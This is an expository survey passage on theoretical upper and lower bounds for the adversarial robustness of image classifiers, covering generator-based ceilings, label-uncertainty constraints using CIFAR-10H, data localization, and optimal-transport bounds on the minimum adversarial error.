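| | 3.0 | 80.0% | 79.9% | 84.3% |

The published ceilings thus apply only to classifiers that misclassify at least 15% (or 1.5%) of the images in every class. A classifier with the same total risk could be more robust if its errors were concentrated in some classes. For the set-based definition of intrinsic robustness, the ImageNet ceiling at ε = 3.0 is 84.3%, less than a point below the trivial ceiling of 85%.

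### Comparison with networks trained on the same images

Classifiers can be compared fairly with the robustness limit only if they are trained on the distribution it describes. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, and 50,000 training and 10,000 test images for the ImageNet classes.

The second dataset, which Zhang and colleagues call ImageNet10, consists of generated images, not ImageNet photographs. They used a generator called BigGAN to produce 128 × 128 pixel images for ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen to match the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and then shrank the images to 32 × 32. BigGAN normally draws its noise from a truncated Gaussian distribution, but they used a standard Gaussian.

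They tested three training methods. Adversarial training comes from Madry and colleagues. TRADES adds an explicit trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and stability under attack. LP-Certify trains a network so that a mathematical proof can rule out successful attacks, but it was too demanding for ImageNet10. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy against an iterative attack.

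| Dataset | Method | Unaltered | ε = 1.0 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | LP-Certify | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| | Adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| | Published ceiling | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| | TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |
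| | Published ceiling | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |

At ε = 2.0 on ImageNet10, the best network reaches 49.1%, almost 33 points below the ceiling. At ε = 3.0 the gap is 52 points. On the generated digits, the gap is 3.4 points at ε = 1.0 and 38 points at ε = 3.0.

Sampling errors in the Lipschitz constant can't explain these gaps. The constant would have to be about 1.9 instead of 14.9 to lower the ImageNet10 ceiling at ε = 2.0 to 49.1%, but the sampling procedure underestimates the constant. The ceiling could still be far above the true limit, because the theorem assumes the generator is as steep everywhere as it is at its steepest point.

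The networks were also small, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Zhang and colleagues trained the adversarial training and TRADES networks only at a budget of 3.0, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat at the smaller budgets. Part of the gap may therefore come from the networks rather than the training methods.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the theoretical claims of inevitable adversarial examples "do not apply to real image distributions". The high upper bounds on robustness do not establish this, because they show only that this particular argument fails to rule out a robust classifier. Evidence that one exists has to come from lower bounds on achievable robustness.

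### Attacks restricted to generated images

To get a lower bound, Zhang and colleagues used the *in-distribution adversarial risk*, which counts only attacks that end at a generated image of the same class. An ordinary attack can change the pixels in any way within the budget, and the result usually isn't an image that the generator could produce. An in-distribution attack on x = gᵢ(z) succeeds if some other noise vector z′ gives a misclassified image gᵢ(z′) within ε of x. This risk is never higher than the ordinary adversarial risk, since the adversary has fewer options.

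The in-distribution robust accuracy of a classifier f is also achievable, in principle, against unrestricted attacks. Changing f to give the true label to every input the generator cannot produce does not change its risk, because those inputs have probability zero. The changed classifier makes errors only on generated images, so an unrestricted adversary can do no better against it than an adversary restricted to generated images can do against f. Intrinsic robustness must therefore lie between the in-distribution robust accuracy of f and the ceiling, provided f has a risk of at least α.

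The construction needs a small correction because the attack uses only the image's own class. The definition therefore ignores cases where, for example, a cat image lies within ε of a misclassified image from the dog generator. The argument is exact if images from different classes are more than ε apart, or if the attack searches all ten generators.

Fawzi and colleagues had found a related construction that doesn't require the true labels. Their modified classifier replaces any input with the nearest generated image and classifies that image instead. Suppose an adversary changes the modified classifier's answer by moving a generated image x to x′, and let y be the generated image nearest to x′. Since y is at least as close to x′ as x is, y lies within twice the perturbation's length of x. The original classifier gives x and y different answers, so its in-distribution robustness at x, the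 distance to the nearest generated image it classifies differently, is at most twice the perturbation's length. The modified classifier's robustness to any perturbation is therefore at least half the original's in-distribution robustness.

Finding a restricted attack is harder than finding an ordinary one, because the adversary changes the noise vector while the budget limits how far the image can change. Zhang and colleagues minimized the distance to the original image plus λ times a loss that rewards misclassification. They adjusted λ in five rounds of binary search, of up to 10,000 optimization steps each, and counted only attacks within the budget. For the digits, they started from a noise vector that reproduced the image as closely as possible. On ImageNet10 such reproductions weren't close enough, so they started from the noise vector that had generated the image.

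They measured the networks every five epochs (passes through the training data) at budgets of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. In every setting, in-distribution robust accuracy was much higher than ordinary robust accuracy and closer to the ceiling, especially on ImageNet10. So most successful attacks on these networks produce images outside the set of generated images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) had already reported that ordinary adversarial examples almost always fall outside the learned image set and that examples within it are much harder to find.

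This difficulty also weakens the lower bound, because an attack that misses a nearby misclassified image makes the in-distribution accuracy look too high. Since the ceiling may be too low, the true limit could lie above or below the measured range. The range still suggests that the limit for the generated images is well above what the networks achieved against ordinary attacks.

### From generated images to real ones

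All these estimates are for images produced by two generators. To apply them to real images, we would need to know how far each generator's distribution is from the distribution of real images. The usual measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we would have to move the generated images to make their distribution match the real one.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that their upper limit on the average distance to a prediction change also holds for real images if we add the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. For ten equally likely classes and a generator with Lipschitz constant L, the limit is about 0.47L plus that distance. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) similarly shows that a classifier's average robustness differs between two distributions by at most a Wasserstein distance between them, computed class by class. The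 paper checks this bound on artificial Gaussian classes in 128 dimensions.

These results concern average distances, whereas the robustness limits from Zhang and colleagues concern the probability of an error region at a fixed perturbation size. An error region can contain 15% of the real images and no generated ones, even if every real image has a generated image very close to it.

We can still transfer a weaker statement. Let w be the Wasserstein distance and pick a tolerance t. We can pair real and generated images so that at most a fraction w/t of the pairs are more than t apart. If a classifier misclassifies at least a fraction α of the real images, at least α − w/t of the generated images lie within t of its error region. Expanding by ε and returning to the real images costs another t in distance and another w/t in probability:

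real adversarial risk at budget ε + 2t ≥ h(generated, α − w/t, ε) − w/t.

With w = 0.01 and t = 0.5, for example, the budget grows by 1.0 and the probabilities drop by two percentage points each time. Zhang and colleagues do not measure w for their generators, and it is difficult to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Their ceilings therefore apply to real digits and photographs only to the extent that we trust the generators.

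### Diffusion models and full ImageNet

Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise over many steps, have largely replaced GANs as the most accurate image generators. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable ceiling based on a diffusion model. The theorem could apply to a diffusion model that uses no fresh randomness after its initial noise, but the constant would be harder to measure because that noise has as many dimensions as the image. If the generator is steep in a single direction, 2,000 random neighbours would capture only about 6% of the slope in 3,072 dimensions, compared with a third in 120 dimensions.

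Researchers have mostly used diffusion models to build robust classifiers. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, removes the noise assuming each possible class in turn, and picks the class that gives the smallest error. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an "optimal" version of this classifier, at both an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The trained version reached 35.94% and 76.95%, respectively.

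The 100% figure doesn't estimate the intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10, because the optimal version comes from a formula that fits the training and test images exactly. The classifier already has every test image with its label, and an attacked image stays close to its original. The estimate that treats isolated sample points as an error region also makes the distribution look far less restrictive than it may be.

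*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves that diffusion classifiers inherently have bounded Lipschitz constants and reports certified robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer, so these figures are lower bounds on the robust accuracy achievable on the test images and don't show how much higher it could go.

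Two other predicted limits from this period don't use isoperimetry. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves to the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks as model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images increased. The curves level off at about 90% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. This is a predicted limit for one family of training methods, not a limit that the data distribution imposes on every classifier. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit from the overlap between classes, so it depends on the labels.

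There also appears to be no generator-based ceiling for the full ImageNet dataset, although robust training has reached that scale. For instance, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models to improve classifiers on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. A ceiling for ImageNet would require measuring 1,000 constants, one per class, and having so many classes could also make the overall ceiling uninformative. If each class has a probability of 0.001, a classifier with 20% risk could misclassify every image in 200 classes and none in the rest. The theorem would then guarantee no growth, and the overall ceiling would be the trivial 80%. Only the per-class ceiling would remain informative, and it would apply only to classifiers that make many errors in every class.

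## What changes when the estimate takes labels into account?

The concentration function does not use the true labels. If we relabeled every CIFAR-10 image at random, the half-space search would still give 6.28%. Zhang and Evans argue that such a figure cannot be a realistic limit for a classification problem, because learning a robust classifier depends on how images and labels occur together.

They also object that the limit covers every classifier with a risk of at least α. The classifier that reaches it may be one that no learning method would produce.

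### Two Gaussian classes

Zhang and Evans illustrate the problem with two equally common classes. Images in one class follow a Gaussian distribution centred on −θ, and those in the other follow one centred on θ, both with the same standard deviation in every direction. An image's true label depends on which side of the midpoint it lies.

For an ℓ2 adversary, they prove that the set of probability α that grows least is a half space at the far end of one of the classes. With a standard deviation of 1, the proof goes as follows:

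1. **Apply the isoperimetric inequality to each class.** If a set contains a share u of one class, it contains 2α − u of the other. Its expansion therefore has a probability of at least ½Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε) + ½Φ(Φ⁻¹(2α − u) + ε).
2. **Show that half spaces attain this bound.** Rotating a half space of probability α produces every split between the classes that a set of this probability can have.
3. **Choose the split.** The bound is concave in u and symmetric between the classes, so it is lowest when the split is as unequal as possible. The half space at the far end of one class has the most unequal split.

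Suppose the class centres lie 4 apart, α is 0.05 and ε is 1. The optimal half space starts 3.28 from the boundary between the classes, 1.28 beyond the centre of the class on that side. Expanding it by ε raises its probability from 5% to 19.5%. A classifier that draws its boundary 0.74 too far to one side also errs on 5% of images, those between the true boundary and its own, but expanding this region by ε raises its probability to 27.7%.

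The first error region gives the intrinsic robustness, 80.5%, but the second is closer to what a learning method would produce. The classifier that reaches 80.5% misclassifies exactly the images in the optimal half space and correctly classifies every image near the class boundary. Each image in that half space has the same label as its neighbours, so even a nearest-neighbour rule would classify it correctly.

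### Scoring the uncertainty of a label

To exclude such classifiers, Zhang and Evans require the error region to contain images that people find hard to label. Let η(x) be the distribution of labels that people would give to image x, so that η(x)_y is the share who would choose class y. The label uncertainty of x is

1 − η(x)_c(x) + max { η(x)_y : y ≠ c(x) },

where c(x) is the label that the dataset assigns to the image. The score is one, minus the share of people who agree with the assigned label, plus the share who choose its most popular rival. The label uncertainty of a set, LU(E), is the average score of the images in it.

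Here are three imagined images, all labelled "cat":

- Everyone says "cat". The score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.
- 60% say "cat", 30% say "dog" and 10% say "deer". The score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7.
- 4% say "cat" and 96% say "dog". The score is 1 − 0.04 + 0.96 = 1.92, so the dataset's label is probably wrong.

A score of 1 means that people choose the most common alternative as often as the assigned label. The score is higher when the people who reject the assigned label agree on an alternative. If half choose the assigned label, "cat", and the other half all choose "dog", the score is 1. If the other half divide evenly among five classes, the score is 0.6.

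The human judgements come from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). Its dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers recruited 2,571 people online, and each person classified 200 images by clicking on one of ten labels in shuffled positions. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers discarded the answers of 14 people who failed too many checks.

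Each image received 51 judgements on average, so one stray click gives an otherwise unanimous image a score of about 0.04. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small that people disagree about some of them. People make so few errors on sharper images that a small number of judgements reveals little.

Zhang and Evans found that more than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

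### Where trained classifiers make their errors

Zhang and Evans expected trained classifiers to err more often on ambiguous images. They trained several networks, with and without adversarial training, and saved intermediate versions. For each version, they calculated the label uncertainty of the test images it misclassified. As the networks became more accurate, the label uncertainty of the images they still misclassified increased, and it was higher than that of randomly chosen images.

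They then examined the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially robust classifiers. The unaltered images that these models misclassified had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images.

The errors are more ambiguous than typical images, but most of them are not very ambiguous. Their average score is 0.23 or less, so at most a third of them can score 0.7 or higher. Some of the errors with the highest scores may be due to wrong labels. If a photo of a dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that predicts "dog" counts as wrong.

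### Adding the constraint

The new estimate searches for the error region that grows least among those with enough label uncertainty:

minimize μ(E(ε)) subject to μ(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ.

One minus this minimum is the intrinsic robustness of the classifiers whose risk is at least α and whose error regions have a label uncertainty of at least γ. The proof is the same as for the ordinary concentration function. Setting γ = 0 gives the original problem. Raising γ rules out some sets, so the intrinsic robustness can only fall or stay the same.

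In practice, the researcher must estimate the label distributions as well as the probabilities. Let δ_η be the average error of the estimated label distributions, where the error for one image is the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. Zhang and Evans prove that if the set family and the sample grow together under conditions like those of the earlier convergence theorem, the estimate ends up between the true constrained values for thresholds γ − δ_η/α and γ + δ_η/α. This range narrows only if the label distributions are estimated more accurately, no matter how many images are used.

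The range can be wide because δ_η is divided by α. Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17, the lower end of the range for leading models. With α = 0.08, an average error of 0.0136 is enough to reduce the lower threshold to zero, where the theorem no longer separates the constrained estimate from the original one. If 2% of people would choose one particular wrong label for an image, 51 judgements give an expected error of about 0.03 for that image. The theorem assumes the worst case, in which all these errors fall inside the error region and shift its score in the same direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

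The search algorithm places balls (for ℓ2) or cubes (for ℓ∞) one at a time, as in the earlier ball search of Mahloujifar and colleagues. It also computes the label uncertainty of the images each candidate would add, and skips the candidate if this is below γ. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the constraint applies to the average over the whole error region. A region could meet the threshold by combining a very ambiguous ball with an unambiguous one that hardly grows when expanded, but the algorithm would skip the second ball.

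### Results on CIFAR-10

Only the test images have human labels, so Zhang and Evans had 5,000 images for the search. For classifiers with at least 8% risk and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the constraint lowers their estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%.

Zhang and Evans attribute these 8 points to images with uncertain labels. The best network at the time, with about the same risk, reached 66%, so 16 points remain unexplained. They conclude that such images may explain the vulnerability of the best models better than concentration, which accounts for only about 2 points here.

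The next table shows their results for α = 0.05, averaged over five trials. Both searches use the same balls or cubes, so they are meant to differ only in the constraint. Each cell shows the risk of the region found, then the estimated limit on robust accuracy, both on the held-out images.

| Norm | ε | No label constraint | Label uncertainty at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4.50% → 93.86% | 5.06% → 92.61% |
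| | 8/255 | 4.76% → 92.36% | 4.85% → 90.98% |
| | 16/255 | 5.30% → 87.89% | 4.79% → 83.83% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 5.41% → 93.51% | 5.36% → 91.70% |
| | 1.0 | 6.00% → 92.22% | 5.32% → 87.75% |
| | 1.5 | 5.67% → 91.82% | 5.69% → 82.87% |

At a budget of 8/255, the constraint lowers the estimate by only 1.4 points, and the constrained results have a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The reduction grows with the budget. Under ℓ2, it is 1.8 points at a budget of 0.5 and 9 points at 1.5.

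The 8-point fall at 8% risk is much larger than the fall at 5% risk for the same adversary. Raising the risk from 5% to 8% lowers robust accuracy by about 9 points with the constraint, and by 2 to 4 points without it. Large groups of ambiguous images may be that spread out, or the search may be worse at finding good sets when it needs 400 images instead of 250. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

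### Is 82% a maximum?

Like the other set-based estimates, the 82% figure is a lower bound on the limit, up to sampling error. The true limit for classifiers with at least 8% clean error could be as high as 92%, so the estimate does not show that 82% is "the maximum robustness one can hope for" from them, as Zhang and Evans describe it.

The constraint makes the search harder, so it may increase the error of the estimate. The search results don't rule out a true limit of 90% with the constraint. The reported fall from 90% to 82% is evidence that labels matter, but we cannot tell how much of the fall comes from the constraint and how much from the algorithm's failure to find the best set.

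A separate problem is that Zhang and Evans took the 0.17 threshold from the errors of existing models, so even an exact limit would apply only to classifiers that err in a similar way. A new training method might produce a classifier with 8% risk that errs on less ambiguous images, and the limit would not cover it. Their experiments make this less likely, since more accurate networks made their errors on more ambiguous images. But that trend is also a reason to vary the threshold with α, and they used 0.17 for risks from 1% to 15%.

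The constraint also reveals little about which errors a trained network makes on perturbed images. Label uncertainty is an average over images from the distribution, so parts of the error region with probability zero don't affect it. In the experiments with generated images, most successful attacks on trained networks appeared to end outside the set of images the generator could produce. A classifier can meet the constraint exactly and still make many errors outside that set.

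Perturbations can also make an image ambiguous. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%, because some ℓ∞ perturbations produce images that no longer fit their original labels. The benchmark count and the error-region count differ on such images, so Bartoldson and colleagues' 90% and Zhang and Evans's 82% measure different things.

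### Abstaining on ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans also let an adversarially trained network from 2019 abstain on the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the network had failed under attack on every excluded image, its robust accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%.

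These figures imply that the network classified about 120 of the 200 excluded images correctly when they were unaltered, but only about 30 when they were attacked. So its robust accuracy on these most ambiguous images was around 15%, compared with almost 60% overall.

The excluded images account for only about 170 of the roughly 4,050 images that the network failed to classify robustly. Ambiguous images are much easier to attack, but there are too few of them to explain most of the network's failures directly. They have a larger effect on the constrained estimate because the error region must also contain their neighbours, so its expansion can reach many unambiguous images.

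The experiment used human judgements to decide when to abstain. A deployed classifier would receive images that nobody has labelled, so it would need a way to predict the uncertainty.

### Can software replace the human judges?

Few datasets have soft labels, which record the distribution of people's answers for each image instead of a single label. Collecting them is feasible for small images with ten classes. Peterson and colleagues paid each participant $1.50, about $3,900 in total. At the same rate, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would need about 2.6 million judgements and cost about $19,000. A dataset with 1,000 classes would be harder, because people could not choose from a short list of labels.

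Zhang and Evans tried to avoid this work with confident learning, a method that uses a trained classifier's predicted probabilities to find labels that are probably wrong. They applied it to the CIFAR-10 test images and compared the images it flagged with the human judgements. More than 30% of the flagged images had a human label uncertainty of zero. They also varied how many images the method flagged, and in every case fewer than a quarter of them had a human label uncertainty above 0.5. They advise caution in combining such a method with their estimate.

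*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) also found a mismatch, this time on handwritten digits. In the study, 480 people judged digits from MNIST and from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of artificial images that blend two digits and have model-generated labels. The answer most people gave differed from the original label for about 33% of the artificial images but only about 3% of the MNIST images. This suggests that a model's uncertainty can't simply substitute for people's, even on digits. The study also provides soft labels for part of MNIST, although with only about six judgements per image.

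### Localized classes

Label uncertainty adds labels to a theory that began without them. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* instead starts from the classes and works out what they must look like for a robust classifier to exist. It counts errors the way benchmarks do, so a classifier can be vulnerable without making any ordinary errors. It also allows the same image to have different labels with different probabilities.

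The central property is localization, which that paper calls concentration. A class is (C, ε, δ)-localized if some set S contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images but has volume at most C·e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) changed the name in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, the property that the concentration function describes.

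They illustrate the difference with images drawn uniformly from a cube with side length a. As a shrinks, the images become more localized because they occupy less of the space. But if the adversary's budget is the number of pixels it may change, their bound on how quickly sets grow is the same for every a.

**Localization is necessary.** Suppose the images lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 perturbations of size ε. Then at least one class is localized. The proof has three steps:

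1. At least one class k has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier answers k, and let S be the part of A that lies more than ε from every other answer. S contains at least 1 − δ of class k.
2. Expanding S by ε gives a set inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of A's volume is at least the nth root of S's volume plus ε times the nth root of the ball's volume.
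3. A has no more volume than the whole ball, so the volume of S is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of A, which is at most e^(−nε) times that of A.

With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 1% of the ball's radius, S can occupy at most one part in 10¹³ of the region A. If all K classes are equally common, the theorem applies to each of them, with Kδ in place of δ.

The paper infers that photographs are probably localized, since people classify them well despite small perturbations. It also notes that people sometimes confuse a badly written 5 with a 6 yet seem very robust to small perturbations, which suggests that limits based on the growth of an error region are too pessimistic. The half-space estimates already address part of this objection.

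Pal and colleagues extended the necessary condition to adversaries who may change a few pixels by any amount. A robust classifier can then exist only if a class occupies a volume of at most C·e^(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of pixels the adversary may change. For MNIST and 10 pixels, the exponential factor is 0.88, so the condition rules out almost nothing at small budgets.

**Separation between the classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists.** Localization alone is not enough, because all the classes could occupy the same small region. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction κ of class k lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + κ.

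The classifier outputs k at every point within ε of S_k, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. If an image in S_k is more than 2ε from all the other sets, a perturbation of size ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so the output is still k. At most a fraction δ + κ of images do not meet these conditions. The proof works for any distance metric and does not use the volumes of the sets.

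*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* gives an example of such data for which an earlier impossibility theorem sets no limit on robustness. One class fills a cap of radius 0.1 on a high-dimensional sphere, and the other class covers the rest. The distances of the first class's images from the cap's centre are uniform between 0 and 0.1, which makes the density infinite at the centre. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends on the peak density, so it gives no limit here. A flat boundary along the cap's edge separates the classes, and an adversary who can move an image by at most 0.01 can push only the outer 10% of the first class across it.

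### Checking the conditions on real images

The existence theorem does not provide a way to find the sets or to learn the classifier from data, as *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* notes. For any dataset size, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but an accurate and robust one is impossible to learn. The construction includes a feature that matches the label perfectly but is so small that an adversary can set it to zero. A robust classifier has to ignore this feature and rely on others that are much harder to learn.

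Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* that the earlier theory gives no way to verify separation on real data or to find the sets. They derive explicit conditions for Gaussian classes, using an ellipsoid around each class centre as that class's set.

This choice of sets can require far more separation between classes than robustness does. For two standard normal classes in 3,072 dimensions, with a budget of 1 and δ and κ of 5% each, balls around the centres satisfy the condition only if the centres are about 22 apart, while half spaces that face away from each other satisfy it at a distance of 5.3. In high dimensions almost all of a Gaussian class lies far from its centre, so a ball that contains most of one class also contains most of the other unless the centres are very far apart.

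For real images, Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply their method to the output of a pretrained network instead of to the pixels. They prove that if this output is close to a mixture of Gaussians, the guaranteed accuracy falls only gradually as the output departs from that mixture.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured localization in photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the smallest box, aligned with the principal components, that contained all the images. They then computed λ, the rate at which the box's volume, e^(−λn), shrinks as the dimension n grows. To get enough images, they created at least 30,000 altered copies per class. The seed classes became more localized as the resolution increased, with their average λ rising from 0.80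 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

The same measurement shows why localization is weak evidence of robustness. For all the seed images together, λ was 0.43 at 32 × 32 and 2.31 at 96 × 96. So the whole dataset is also strongly localized, mainly because photographs look nothing like random pixels.

Trained networks did not benefit from the extra localization. One classifier was built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. The average squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed to fool it on 90% of seed images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total ℓ2 length of the change doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29, but if the larger images had only repeated each pixel, the length would have had to grow by a factor of 6.25 for the same robustness.

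Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are separated, a test they call generally intractable for real image distributions. But on a finite set of labelled images, we can compute the distance between every pair with different labels.

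## Can the lowest possible adversarial error be computed directly from labelled images?

The lowest possible adversarial error can be computed directly for a finite set of labelled images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the smallest share of the images that any classifier must get wrong under attack. The method requires no trained classifier and no search over error regions.

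This approach counts errors as benchmarks do, by comparing the classifier's label for the altered image with the original image's label. Unlike the concentration estimates, it doesn't assume a minimum risk α, so it can set a limit on robustness even where a classifier could label every unaltered image correctly.

### Conflicts between images

Suppose a cat image and a dog image lie so close together that one perturbed image x′ is within ε of both. Whichever label a classifier gives x′, that label is wrong for at least one of the two images, and the adversary can cause an error by changing that image into x′. The two images therefore conflict, meaning that no classifier can withstand the adversary on both.

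Conflicts can be found just by measuring distances between images. By the triangle inequality, two conflicting images are at most 2ε apart. Conversely, if two images are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of each, and it is a valid image because its pixel values lie between those of the two images.

Suppose each "image" is a single number and ε is 0.3. Class A has the points 0, 1 and 2, and class B has 1.5, 5 and 6. Points of different classes conflict if they are at most 0.6 apart, so 1.5 conflicts with 1 and with 2. A classifier that answers A below 3 and B above it gets only 1.5 wrong. The conflicts force every classifier to get at least one of the six points wrong, so the minimum error is 1/6.

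To find this minimum in general, we look for the largest matching, the largest collection of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. Each pair forces at least one error, and no two pairs share an image, so there are at least as many errors as pairs. In the example, the largest matching has one pair.

Kőnig's theorem, a result about graphs with two sides, guarantees that some classifier makes no more than this many errors. It provides a set of images, one from each matched pair, that includes at least one image from every conflict. The classifier is allowed to err on these images. No two remaining images from different classes share a perturbed image, so the classifier can correctly label every point within ε of a remaining image.

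In the example, the minimum error is zero until ε reaches 0.25, then 1/6 until ε reaches 1.5, when the points 2 and 5 begin to conflict and the minimum rises to 1/3. At ε = 2, each point of class A can be paired with a different conflicting point of class B, and the minimum is 1/2, no better than guessing.

### From matching to optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal let the cost of moving an image of class A onto an image of class B be 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest average cost and the two classes are equally common, then

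minimum adversarial error = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, one of the three points in class A has a transport cost of 0 and the other two have a transport cost of 1, so C = 2/3 and the minimum error is again 1/6.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, and under mild conditions on the perturbations, some classifier attains the minimum. For a restricted set of classifiers, such as networks with a given architecture, the formula gives a lower bound on the error. The transport plan also gives an optimal attack, which moves both images of each matched pair to the same point, so the classifier can do no better than chance on that pair.

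*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* also derives transport formulas for the lowest error under attack. Based on these formulas, it suggests training normally on adversarially altered data instead of training adversarially on normal data.

### Budgets at which conflicts appear

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and horses. For each dataset, they computed all four million distances between the two classes, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and ran a standard matching algorithm.

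In a follow-up paper, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) used all 5,000 training images per class for the same class pairs. They found that the minimum loss rises above zero only at ℓ2 budgets of about 3.0 for MNIST and 4.0 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is about eight times the budget of 0.5 that Zhang and Evans used.

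Under ℓ∞, the 2019 bound is zero for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at almost every budget below 0.5. At 0.5 it jumps to 50%, because a uniformly mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so every pair conflicts. For CIFAR-10, the bound is positive only above 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) reports a similar result for cats and dogs, with a minimum error of zero at budgets as high as 40/255.

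On CIFAR-10, trained networks fail at much smaller budgets than the bound requires. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training under ℓ2 stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had 97% accuracy on unaltered images. It failed at less than half the budget at which conflicts between training images begin to raise the minimum error, so those conflicts can't explain its failure. On MNIST, training failed at a budget where conflicts were already common enough to raise the minimum.

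### The lowest possible cross-entropy loss

Training usually minimizes cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. This difference could explain part of the gap between the error of trained networks and the minimum error, so the 2021 paper also calculates the lowest possible cross-entropy.

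Let q be the lowest probability the adversary can make the classifier assign to an image's correct class. If two images conflict, the classifier's probabilities for the two classes at the shared perturbed image add up to 1, so their q values add up to at most 1. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that for every set of q values that satisfies these constraints, some classifier achieves it. The remaining problem, minimizing the average of −ln q under these constraints, is convex.

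In the example on the line, the points 0, 5 and 6 have no conflicts, so each can have q = 1. If the point 1.5 has probability q, the points 1 and 2 can each have probability 1 − q. The total loss, −ln q − 2 ln(1 − q), is smallest at q = 1/3. The lowest average loss over the six points is about 0.32, compared with a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when every point has probability 1/2.

A general-purpose solver is slow on this problem, so Bhagoji and colleagues wrote their own algorithm. It starts by giving all images of a class the same q, equal to that class's share of the sample. A maximum-flow calculation then either confirms these values or splits the images into those that should have a higher q and those that should have a lower one, and the algorithm repeats this on each part. It takes tens of seconds on the benchmark datasets and was up to 3,000 times faster than the general solver,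 which took more than 10,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at budgets above 5.6.

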